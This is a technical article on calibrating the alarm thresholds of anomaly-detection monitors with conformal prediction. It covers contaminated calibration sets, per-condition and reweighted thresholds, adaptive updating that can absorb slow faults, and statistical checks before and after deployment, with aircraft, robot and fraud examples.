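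Real scores overlap more than this. Bashari and colleagues prove a bound that allows for overlap. If the set contains $n_0$ nominal examples and $n_1$ hidden faults, and $G$ is the average share of the hidden faults at or below the threshold, then

$$P(\text{false alarm})\le \alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-G).$$

In the example, $n_0$ is 9,800, $n_1$ is 200 and $G$ is 101/200, so the bound is about 0.01%. If $G$ is below $1-\alpha$, as it usually is when the score works reasonably well, contamination pushes the false-alarm rate below its target.

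*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* describes this behaviour as failing safe, because contamination makes a search less sensitive without producing false discoveries, which are the worse error for a physicist. For the taxiing aircraft, the same loss of sensitivity is unsafe because it means more missed faults.

Hidden faults with low scores instead lower the threshold slightly. If frozen-camera runs make up 5% of the set and all score low, a 5% false-alarm target becomes an actual rate of about 5.3%. But the monitor won't detect frozen cameras, whether engineers keep or remove these runs.

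### Why deleting the highest scores fails

It is tempting to delete the highest-scoring examples on the assumption that they are faults. Suppose all 10,000 runs were in fact nominal, and the engineers deleted the top 2%. A 1% target applied to the rest would give an actual false-alarm rate of

$$2\%+0.98\times 1\%=2.98\%.$$

The additional false alarms would occur in the conditions that the engineers deleted. For example, if the highest scores came from harmless runs in fog, the monitor would raise an alarm every time it ran in fog.

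Automatic cleaning methods tend to make the same mistake. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that wrongly removes some normal examples, most of them in or near regions where data are sparse, which is where rare harmless conditions lie. The method can remove normal examples even from an uncontaminated set.

*When More References Hurt* (2026) cleaned a set of 51,200 small image patches from steel inspection, 9.5% of which contained part of a defect. Removing the 20% of patches least like those in a trusted set eliminated 78% of the defective ones and reduced contamination to 2.6%. But only 37% of the removed patches were defective, so the method discarded about 6,400 normal patches to remove 3,800 defective ones.

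That trade can make sense for the reference examples a detector uses to compute scores, and in this study it improved the ranking of defects. In a calibration set, losing so many unusual but normal examples would lower the threshold and cause false alarms.

Methods for finding wrong labels can be unfair to small groups too. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) created a two-class dataset in which one class made up 10% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. A standard detector rated examples from the small class least trustworthy because the classifier it relied on was less confident about them. After the researchers adjusted the classifier's confidence to match how often it was right, the detector flagged examples from both classes. They warn that without this adjustment, a minority group might disappear from the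 cleaned data.

### Inspecting before removing

Bashari and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which a person inspects the highest-scoring examples and removes only the real faults. Everything else stays, including the strange but harmless cases, and the engineers recompute the threshold.

They tested this on six image datasets, with a 1% false-alarm target and enough time to label 50 examples. The last two columns compare the number of outliers detected with the number detected without cleaning the set.

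| Treatment of the set | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Detection, 1% contamination | Detection, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Inspect the top 50 and remove only outliers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Label a random 50 and use only the normal ones | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
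| Remove every outlier (needs perfect labels) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Deleting the highest scores gave the most detections, but only by exceeding the false-alarm target. This happened even though the researchers deleted exactly as many examples as there were outliers, a number engineers would not normally know. The small, clean random set was less useful than a large set with some contamination. It never triggered an alarm, because 50 examples are too few to support a 1% limit.

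In the earlier example with 200 hidden faults, inspecting the top 50 runs would reduce the share of missed faults from about half to 26%. Inspecting the top 100 would reduce it to 1%, even though 100 faults would remain in the set. This takes little work, since 100 runs are only 1% of the total.

Bashari and colleagues' proof covers up to $\alpha(n+1)$ inspections, which is 100 in this case. In one of their experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target even when they inspected more. The method depends on people recognising a fault when they see one. It also can't find faults whose scores are ordinary.

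Engineers can sometimes clean a set using other evidence. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, calculates the effect of any filter that removes suspicious examples. If the filter keeps a share $p_c$ of the nominal examples and $p_d$ of the faults, the contamination afterwards is

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon\,p_d}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_c+\varepsilon\,p_d}.$$

If 2% of the collected runs are faulty, a filter that keeps 99% of nominal runs and 30% of faulty ones reduces the faulty share to 0.6%, while a filter that keeps 90% of both leaves it at 2%.

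The filter also does harm if it tends to remove nominal examples with high scores. Wang shows that this harm disappears if, among nominal examples, the filter's decisions are independent of the score. A filter based on maintenance records may come close to this. Removing every run made in the week before a mechanic replaced a sensor is likely to catch real faults, and it should remove healthy runs regardless of their scores. Removing runs because the pictures look strange would probably remove healthy runs that score high because of fog.

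Contamination does less harm when engineers use the examples only to correct scores, as Han and colleagues did with up to eight defect-free factory pictures. The correction still improved the ranking of defective images when they replaced up to three of the eight with pictures of defective products, but its ability to locate defects within an image declined after fewer replacements.

This result doesn't apply to thresholds, because Han and colleagues did not set any. With eight pictures, the lowest false-alarm limit the rank rule can support is 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold for that limit is the highest of the eight scores, so one defective picture could determine it.

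### Duplicates and the final record

Copies of one event, such as consecutive frames, repeated uploads of the same file, or versions of a prompt that differ by a few words, should count once. They are especially misleading when some are in the calibration data and others are in the test data. Han and colleagues used a factory dataset that contains several pictures of each scene under different lighting. When they removed from the test every picture of a scene they had used for the correction, the improvement in detection shrank but remained positive for most detectors.

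Engineers should not remove independent runs just because they look alike. If 900 of 1,000 taxi runs took place on uneventful clear days, all 900 belong in the set. Thinning them out would give the other 100 runs too much influence on the threshold.

The last step is to freeze the set and record its origin. For injected faults, Possenti and colleagues' toolkit automatically saves the type of fault, the affected part of the sensor, the severity and the random seeds for every altered frame, so anyone with the original recording can recreate the frame exactly. For real recordings, engineers should note the date, place, device, software version and labeller. They should also note whether they selected each example at random, sought it out or saved it after an alarm, because nobody can later correct for the selection method without knowing what it was.

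The record should also list every example the engineers removed and why. If they later find another hidden fault, they can issue a new version of the set, recompute the threshold and see what changed.

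## Separate thresholds, reweighting and updating

Engineers can't always record a new calibration set when the existing one has the wrong mix of conditions. They can instead compute a separate threshold for each condition, weight the examples to match the mix in service, or adjust the threshold while the system runs.

### A threshold for each condition

In Mondrian calibration, engineers split the calibration set by condition and apply the rank rule within each part, so the threshold $q_g$ for condition $g$ depends only on that condition's $n_g$ nominal examples. The false-alarm limit then holds in every condition, regardless of how common each one is, provided that new examples are exchangeable with the recorded ones from the same condition.

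In the fog example, the pooled threshold of 2.26 gave a false alarm rate of 1.2% in clear weather and 77% in fog. Separate thresholds of 1.64 for clear weather and 4.64 for fog give 5% in both, and the monitor catches 97% of clear-weather faults instead of 89%. In fog, it also catches 97% of faults if fog raises their scores by 3, as it does for harmless inputs, but only 13% if fog doesn't raise their scores.

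*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* warns that engineers must define the groups before they see the test results. Otherwise, someone could remove the alarms by grouping the runs that caused them as a separate condition.

Grouping by the anomaly score is also risky. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) groups events this way to calibrate a classifier of short-lived astronomical events, which returns a set of possible labels for each event. Among the most anomalous fifth of events, separate calibration raised the share of sets containing the right label from 82.4% to the 95% target. A monitor that set a separate alarm threshold for each fifth in the same way would flag 5% of every fifth, including the most ordinary one.

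The monitor must also recognise the condition at runtime. If it classifies clear weather as fog, it misses most clear-weather faults, and the reverse error raises alarms on most harmless inputs. Engineers can preserve the false-alarm limit by sorting the calibration examples with the same imperfect recogniser that the monitor will use. This doesn't help with faults that resemble a harmless condition. For example, a misted lens may look like fog, and the monitor then applies its most lenient threshold to a failing camera.

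### Conditions with few examples

With separate thresholds, each condition needs the rank rule's minimum of 19 examples for a 5% limit. In general, $n$ examples can't support a limit below $1/(n+1)$. With too few examples, the rule gives an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm in that condition. Engineers who use the highest recorded score as the threshold instead get an average false-alarm rate of $1/(n+1)$, which exceeds their limit.

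Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, measured this effect in forecasts for Alzheimer's patients. Their models predict several later test results, with a range around each. Coverage is the share of visits with every result inside its range, so a visit that isn't covered corresponds to a false alarm. When a group was too small, the researchers used its highest calibration score as the threshold. Overall, coverage closely followed the expected $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases in the group, but groups with a single case reached about 60% instead of 50%.

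The table gives coverage for four high-risk groups, with a target of 95%.

| Group | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds | Separate thresholds after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% |
| High score on a dementia rating scale | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Low score on a cognitive test | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |

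Separate thresholds did more harm here than the pooled one, as in the recession study. Of 68 combinations of group, model and target, 44% fell more than a percentage point short of the target with pooled thresholds, and 71% did with separate thresholds.

The repair has two parts. The researchers train ten models on different subsets of the patients, so that each patient gets a score from a model that never saw them. Combining these scores within each group raised the typical number of calibration visits from about 17 to 78. They then set a minimum by taking the larger of the group's own threshold and the pooled one:

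$$q_g^*=\max(q_g,\ q_{\text{pooled}}).$$

This met the target in 91% of the combinations. The minimum made little difference for single groups, but it helped some small overlapping groups. For patients with both the risk gene and a low cognitive score, it raised coverage from 89% to 93%.

The repair has drawbacks for a monitor. Because the scores come from ten different models, the theory guarantees only that the false-alarm rate will be at most about twice the limit. Raising a threshold to the pooled value can't add false alarms, but it can cause misses. If engineers set thresholds from recorded failures, the lower of the two values is the cautious choice.

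Groups above the minimum size can still have unstable thresholds. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted 4,591 people's attitudes to AI, with 12 demographic groups and a 90% coverage target. This target requires at least nine calibration cases per group, and each group had between 32 and 355. With separate thresholds, the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups grew from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. When a group's threshold is based on 32 cases, its coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

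Much of the gap is noise from small test groups, since the groups' average coverage under the pooled threshold differed by only 5.6 points. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst-covered group from 86.7% to 92.5%.

Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that moves each group's threshold towards the pooled one:

$$q_g^{\text{new}}=w_g\,q_g+(1-w_g)\,q_{\text{pooled}},\qquad w_g=\frac{n_g}{n_g+50}.$$

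This compromise reduced the gap to 13.3 points, barely below the pooled result. It works badly when conditions differ greatly. For example, if 50 foggy runs give a threshold of 4.64 and the pooled threshold is 2.26, the compromise threshold is 3.45, and about a third of harmless foggy runs still trigger alarms.

Engineers can also rescale the scores before pooling them, by subtracting each condition's average score and dividing by its spread. They then apply the rank rule to the pooled results. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses this approach for robots, with a separate average and spread for each moment and each patch of the camera image. A rare condition then needs only enough examples to estimate an average and a spread, but the method fails if the condition's highest scores are more extreme than expected from its spread.

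### The transaction-fraud example

Separate thresholds correct for differences between groups, but they don't protect against changes within a group. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested a model that classifies Bitcoin transactions as legal or illicit. The model returns every label that passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of transactions whose true label is among the labels returned. About 10% of transactions were illicit.

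A pooled threshold with a 90% target gave 90.1% coverage overall but only 68.1% for illicit transactions. Coverage of illicit transactions fell to 45.9% in later data and to 8.3% after a darknet market shut down. Overall coverage meanwhile rose to 93.2%, so anyone watching only that figure would have thought the model was improving.

With a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illicit transactions was 90.4% in the calibration period. It then collapsed in 14 of 15 repetitions, typically three time steps before the shutdown. Later illicit transactions did not resemble the calibration examples, so their scores had a different distribution.

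A separate threshold can also meet its target but be too lenient to be useful. In a related experiment, the model assigned a near-zero probability of being illicit to about a tenth of the illicit calibration examples. To cover 90% of the class, the threshold had to be so lenient that in 14 of 15 repetitions it did not rule out "illicit" for any transaction. Similarly, a monitor can meet a limit on misses with a threshold so low that it always raises an alarm.

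### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting keeps a single threshold but corrects the mix behind it. Each calibration example gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\text{frequency of its condition in service}}{\text{frequency of its condition in the calibration set}}.$$

The threshold is the lowest score $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le\tau}w_i}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\text{new}}}\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the input under test. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary rank rule.

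Suppose fog makes up 500 of the 1,000 harmless examples from a field trial but only 5% of service. Each foggy example gets a weight of 5%/50%, or 0.1, and each clear one gets 95%/50%, or 1.9. The foggy examples now count as 50 and the clear ones as 950. The threshold falls from 4.28 to about 2.26, and the monitor catches 89% of clear-weather faults instead of 22%. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as intended, but the rate in fog is 77%, because reweighting does not equalise the rates across conditions.

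The oversampled examples remain useful because most false alarms at a threshold of 2.26 come from fog, and 500 foggy examples give a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate in fog than 50 would. The uncertainty in the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 examples in the correct mix.

A common summary of what reweighting costs is the effective sample size,

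$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about 552 here and wrongly suggests a loss of precision. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, caution that this number ignores where the heavily weighted examples lie among the scores, so two sets with the same effective size can support very different alarms.

### What reweighting can't supply

If the set contains no foggy examples, the weight for fog would be 5% divided by zero, and there would be no foggy score to apply it to. Weighting the clear examples equally leaves the threshold at 1.64, which is far too low for fog. Hennhöfer and Preisach state more generally that reweighting can't recover a region of normal operation that has no calibration examples.

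A few examples may not be enough either. Suppose that 2 of 100 calibration runs are foggy, but half of the runs in service are. Each foggy run gets a weight of 25 and all the weights add up to 100, so the effective sample size is only about 8. A new foggy run adds another 25, which is 20% of the new total. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold becomes infinite when the new input's share exceeds the limit $\alpha$. With a 5% limit, the monitor can therefore never raise an alarm in fog.

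Reweighting also assumes that the distribution of scores within each condition stays the same. If the trial's fog was only light mist and the aircraft later meets dense fog, the threshold will be wrong even if the share of fog is correct.

Engineers need to know how often each condition occurs in service. They can count named conditions, for instance from weather records. For conditions without clear boundaries, they can train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from service inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that this works with unlabelled data, but that weights within a class are harder to obtain because they require the test labels. A threshold set from failures has this difficulty, because engineers would need to know what share of failures in service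 happens in fog, which may differ from fog's share of all runs.

Estimated weights don't have to be perfect. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* simulates harmless scores that became 25% larger after calibration, which doubled the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%. Correct weights lowered it to about 4.5%, and adding random errors to them made little difference. Larger systematic errors are a greater concern. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a bound for a procedure that limits the share of alarms that are false. If the weights may be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the bound raises a 5% limit to about 7.2% in a large batch.

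Weights learned from live data can also hide the events the monitor should find, a risk noted in the physics paper. If many recent inputs contain faults, the classifier gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble them, and the threshold rises. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) recommends checking weights against incoming data before they are used, but a close match doesn't prove the incoming data are healthy.

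### Updating during operation

Conditions can keep changing after deployment, and Ho and colleagues warn that thresholds computed from earlier data may then stop fitting. Adaptive conformal methods respond by moving the threshold as new results arrive. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate, $\alpha_t$ is the level that sets the threshold at time $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 if a harmless input triggers an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. With a 5% target and $\gamma=0.01$, each false alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which makes the next alarm harder to trigger. Each harmless input that doesn't trigger an alarm raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one harmless input in 20 triggers an alarm.

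Adding up the steps shows that the average false-alarm rate over 10,000 harmless inputs must be within about one percentage point of the target, no matter how the data change. The rule achieves this average by reacting to past errors, so it may allow a burst of false alarms after a sudden change. Someone also has to determine which alarms were false.

Other methods need no labels. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses pretrained models to forecast a signal and takes the forecast error as the anomaly score. The threshold is a weighted quantile of recent errors, with weights between 0 and 1. After every ten observations, the method adjusts the weights so that recent p-values spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they should during normal operation. If the signal repeats, the method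 can learn to give more weight to errors from the same part of earlier cycles.

Giving old data less weight raises the smallest possible p-value. If the weights add up to $W$, that minimum is $1/(W+1)$, so a 1% false-alarm limit needs a total weight of at least 99. A simpler method multiplies each weight by 0.9 at every step, but this gives a total of only 10, which is too low for a limit below about 9%.

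Martinez Gil and colleagues tested their method on seven collections of signals with three forecasting models. Its average false-alarm rates were 7.7% to 8.4%, compared with 10.7% to 12.0% for calibration fixed in advance. They chose each method's alarm level using the test labels, so an operator couldn't expect the same rates. Results also varied widely between collections.

### Slow faults that become normal

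The same adjustment that reduces false alarms can hide a real fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects the start of an anomalous period and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which limits repeated alarms. This helps if an operator has seen the first alarm. But if a fault develops too slowly to trigger an alarm, the threshold adapts to it without anyone noticing.

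Their simulations show why scores alone can't distinguish normal drift from a developing fault. In one, the signal's average rose by one standard deviation every 500 steps until it had moved by more than ten, and the test counted every step as normal. A wearing bearing could produce the same pattern.

A running average shows how the absorption works. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) selects unusual video frames with a threshold based on the running mean and spread of recent scores. The mean follows

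$$\mu_t=(1-a)\mu_{t-1}+a\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the latest score and $a$ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose that $a$ is 0.01, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and a fault raises the scores by 0.01 standard deviations per step. The running mean trails the scores by only about one standard deviation, so alarms remain rare. After 1,000 steps the scores have risen by ten standard deviations, and a threshold frozen at the start would flag almost every input.

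A fixed alarm budget has a similar effect. *EcoDefender* (2025), a monitor for gateways that connect small devices to the internet, can adjust its threshold without labels to maintain a set alarm rate. If a lasting fault raised every score, such a rule would raise the threshold until only the budgeted share of inputs triggered an alarm.

### Safeguards against absorption

The main safeguard is a frozen reference set, to which engineers never add later data. They can also run an adaptive threshold to detect sudden events alongside a frozen one to detect slow changes. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) notes that with a frozen threshold, a change in a system's typical scores appears as a gradual rise in alarms.

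A frozen reference can't reveal a fault that barely changes the score. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added a growing error, or drift, to the velocity readings of four simulated robots. The monitor predicted each robot's next readings and compared its prediction errors with those recorded before the drift. It detected almost no cases below a critical rate of drift and nearly all of them above it. For one robot, the critical rate ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings.

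Another robot, which hops on one leg, could fall before the detector raised an alarm. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. Even with almost no drift, the robot fell in about half of its runs.

Hong's detectors also missed every error that rose and fell in a regular cycle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cyclic error never exceeded 0.5, a size that a steady drift of 0.003 per step passes after 167 steps. Systems that can fail this way still need an independent check on the sensor.

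Engineers should also limit how far the threshold can move from its frozen value. Limiting each update isn't enough, since a threshold that rises by 1% a day reaches nearly 38 times its starting value after a year. They can choose the total limit by testing each proposed threshold on recorded failures. In the clear-weather example, raising the threshold from 1.64 to 2.5 would lower detection from 97% to 84%, which may be a reason to reject the update.

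When a larger change is due, a person should confirm its cause. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that a monitor suspend its decisions after a change of operating regime and retrain on data from the new normal conditions. It also suggests scheduling retraining when operators change a machine's settings. But a fault can look like a new regime and trigger automatic retraining. Before the monitor is retrained, an engineer should find evidence of the cause other than the scores, such as a maintenance record or an inspection of the bearing, and keep the new data out of the calibration set until then.

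The system also needs a safe way to operate while the monitor's decisions are suspended. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) describes a suitable fallback for a simulated car among pedestrians. When its predictions become unreliable, the car avoids everywhere a pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. A car with this fallback could keep driving cautiously while engineers investigate, without relying on either the old or the new threshold.

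## Checking a calibration set before and after deployment

A monitor can pass an overall test even though its calibration set has serious gaps. Before deployment, engineers can look for them by breaking down the test results by condition, recomputing the threshold from parts of the set, and estimating how much of the conditions the monitor will meet in service is missing from the set. After deployment, they can compare the monitor's actual error rates with the intended ones.

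### Both error rates for every condition

Suppose engineers allow 5% for each kind of error and test the taxiing monitor on 320 nominal runs and 45 faulty ones. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 of 300: 4% (2.3–6.9%) | 2 of 40: 5% (1.4–16.5%) |
| Fog | 3 of 20: 15% (5.2–36%) | 0 of 5: 0% (0–43%) |
| Both | 15 of 320: 4.7% | 2 of 45: 4.4% |

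The pooled rates meet both limits, but the false-alarm rate in fog is probably too high. The monitor missed none of the five faults in fog, but five faults are too few to rule out a true miss rate of 40%. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which remain usable when counts are small. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used them for a test of wearable sensors with only five examples of each activity.

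When engineers test many conditions, some will look bad by chance. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, ten or more false alarms in 100 runs occur only 2.8% of the time, so that result would be suspicious for a single condition. For ten conditions, engineers can divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the threshold to 12 false alarms. In very large tests, even a harmless excess becomes statistically significant, so *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends fixing a tolerance in advance, typically between one and five percentage points.

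Engineers should report the two error rates separately, because a combined score can hide a poorly set threshold. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained versions of the same storm-forecasting model. The score was hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. At a threshold for extreme storms, one version scored 29.5% lower than the other. After the researchers rescaled each version's forecasts to match the intensities of real storms, it scored 5.3% higher. The rescaling could not change which places a forecast ranked as stormiest, so the original gap was not evidence that the other version ranked them better.

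### Recomputing the threshold on random halves

To check how much a threshold depends on which runs are in the set, engineers can recompute it from a few hundred random halves of the set. Ward and colleagues averaged the thresholds from 32 such splits, but the spread is more useful here. For a large set of independent runs, the standard deviation of these thresholds is roughly the standard error of the full set's threshold. A half-set's threshold has twice the variance of the full set's, but half of that variance doesn't appear in the spread because every half is drawn from the same full set.

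For 1,000 clear-weather runs with N(0,1) scores and a 5% target, the threshold's standard deviation is about 0.07. A threshold within one standard deviation of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate between about 4.3% and 5.7%. If 5% of the runs are foggy, the standard deviation more than doubles, to 0.15, because fewer scores lie near the threshold. In a small set, the thresholds may fall into two groups, which suggests that one or two runs determine the result. Engineers should inspect those runs.

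The halves must contain whole independent units, or neighbouring frames will end up in both and make the threshold look too stable. Liu and colleagues applied the same principle to estimate the uncertainty in their wind-turbine results, resampling whole turbines, with all their cases, 5,000 times. The monitor's overall score was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its 95% interval was wide, from 0.38 to 0.63, because the 37 test cases came from only 13 turbines. Liu and colleagues also left out one turbine at a time to check whether any one turbine dominated the result.

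Random halves cannot reveal a missing condition, since a condition absent from the full set is absent from every half.

### Withholding one condition at a time

Engineers can find out what a condition contributes by removing its runs from the calibration set, recomputing the threshold, and testing the new threshold on the removed runs. Suppose 19 nominal taxi runs have the following highest scores.

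| Condition | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clear | 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 |
| Rain | 16, 20, 24, 28, 37 |
| Fog | 30, 33, 41, 56 |

Five faulty runs have scores of 25, 31, 35, 48 and 70. The false-alarm limit is 20% to keep the example small. With all 19 runs, the rank rule selects the 16th-lowest score, which is 33. The engineers then withhold each condition in turn.

| Withheld | Threshold | False alarms in that condition | False alarms in all 19 runs | Misses among 5 faults |
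|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Clear | 41 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Rain | 33 | 1 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fog | 26 | 4 of 4 | 6 | 1 |

Leaving the foggy runs out of the calibration set makes the monitor raise false alarms on all four of them, up from two. Total false alarms double to six, or 32% of runs. A test set that also lacked foggy runs would show only two false alarms in 15 runs, or 13%, and the monitor would appear to meet its limit. Leaving out the rainy runs changes nothing, because the share of them above the threshold is close to the share in the whole set. Leaving out the clear-weather runs raises the threshold and causes another miss.

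The same check works for a threshold set from failures. If the engineers place the threshold just below the lowest fault score, 25, withholding the fault that scored 25 raises the threshold, and withholding any other fault leaves it unchanged.

If the scoring model was also trained on the withheld condition, the check will underestimate the harm, because the model's scores already reflect that condition. Engineers should retrain the model without that condition before recomputing the scores.

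This check can only estimate the harm from recorded conditions. If no run includes a misted lens, there is no such data to withhold, and a misted lens could do more harm than any condition in the table.

### Conditions nobody has recorded

The Good–Turing formula, introduced earlier for missing kinds of failure, can also estimate how much of a system's operation in service occurs under conditions missing from the calibration set. The formula dates from wartime work on the German Enigma cipher, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022).

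The reasoning resembles the withholding check. Suppose engineers remove one run at random from a set of $n$. Its condition is absent from the remaining runs only if it occurred exactly once in the full set. If $f_1$ conditions occurred exactly once, the probability of this is $f_1/n$. A new run from the same mix is in the same position as the removed one, so $f_1/n$ also estimates the chance that the next run brings a new condition. More exactly, if condition $i$ has probability $p_i$,

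$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is the average share of service still unrecorded after $n-1$ runs.

For example, suppose engineers draw 400 taxi runs at random from normal service and sort them by weather, time of day and runway surface. Twelve combinations occur once and eight occur twice. The estimate is 12/400, so about 3% of future runs will have a combination that the set lacks. A common approximation for the standard error is

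$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{f_1\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)+2f_2},$$

where $f_2$ is the number of conditions that occurred twice. It comes to 1.3 percentage points here, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.6%.

A related formula helps engineers decide whether more recording is worthwhile. If they increase the set by a fraction $t$, the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new conditions is

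$$t f_1-t^2 f_2+t^3 f_3-\cdots$$

If four combinations occurred three times and two occurred four times, another 200 runs ($t = 0.5$) would add about four new combinations. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the formula can become unstable when $t$ exceeds 1, so engineers should not use it to predict much beyond a doubling of the set.

Both estimates assume that the runs are drawn independently from the mix of conditions in service. If engineers count pictures instead of runs, a single foggy run adds 500 foggy pictures, almost no combination occurs only once, and the estimate falls close to zero. Sets chosen to cover particular conditions make the estimate too high. In the nine-run plan that covered every pair of conditions, no combination repeats, so the formula would give 100%. Engineers should therefore apply it to a random sample of runs from service,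 not to field trials or injected faults.

As with kinds of failure, the answer depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities, then divided them further by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which produced 78 states. With a still finer division, about 95% of the recordings belonged to states with fewer than five examples. They calculated that figure from the observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, and not from $f_1/n$. Their recordings also overlapped in time and came from two people, so they were far from independent. Almost any set will look incomplete if the categories are fine enough. A sensible division separates conditions only where engineers expect the scores or the system's behaviour to differ.

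The Good–Turing estimate does not appear to be in common use for road vehicles. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a different method, which looks for scenes with perception errors that the known conditions don't explain and sends those scenes to experts. This helps to identify a missing condition, whereas Good–Turing estimates only how often missing conditions will occur. Neither method guarantees that the search will end. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards come from a very large number of rare events, finding enough of them before deployment may be too expensive.

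### False alarms in service

After deployment, engineers can compare the false-alarm rate with the target, overall and for each condition. Someone has to check which alarms were false, but when failures are very rare, the share of all runs with an alarm is close to the false-alarm rate. With a 5% target, 2,000 nominal runs should produce about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about ten. A count of 130 would be strong evidence that something had changed or that the calibration set was wrong from the start.

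That comparison is valid if engineers choose the number of runs in advance and test once. If they repeat an ordinary 5% test every day on the growing record, they will eventually get a false warning even if nothing has changed. Valentin recommends a sequential test that remains valid however often engineers look at it. Applied to false alarms, it starts with the number 1 and multiplies it after each nominal run by

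$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ after a false alarm},\qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $p_0$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and $p_1$ is a higher rate that the engineers want to detect. For $p_0=5\%$ and $p_1=10\%$, a false alarm doubles the product, and a run without one multiplies it by 0.947. The product is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 as long as the rate is acceptable. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. Engineers can therefore check it after every run and investigate as soon as it passes 20.

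After 60 nominal runs with three false alarms, the product is about 0.4. With nine, it is about 32, which is enough for a warning. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the test typically needs around 145 nominal runs to detect the change. Smaller increases can take far longer to detect because the product tends to grow only when the true rate exceeds about 7.2%.

Valentin tested the method on a simulated robot whose position estimates ignored a steady drift in its movement. The test checked whether the robot's true position fell within its predicted 90% range as often as it should. Each drift level had 20 runs of 500 steps. The test gave warnings in no runs at half the standard drift, three at the standard drift and nine at double the standard drift, where it missed the other 11. In those nine runs, the median first warning came after about 143 steps.

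Three details matter when engineers apply this test to alarms:

- A threshold computed from a small set may have a true false-alarm rate above 5% from the start, so $p_0$ should include the excess that engineers are willing to tolerate.
- Successive runs don't have to be independent, but the chance of a false alarm must stay within $p_0$ whatever happened before. A week of fog can break this condition and trigger a warning, even if the average over a year is acceptable.
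- Engineers can keep a separate product for each condition and average them. The average is also an e-value, so the limit of 20 still applies. With three conditions, a single product has to reach 60 if the other two are near zero.

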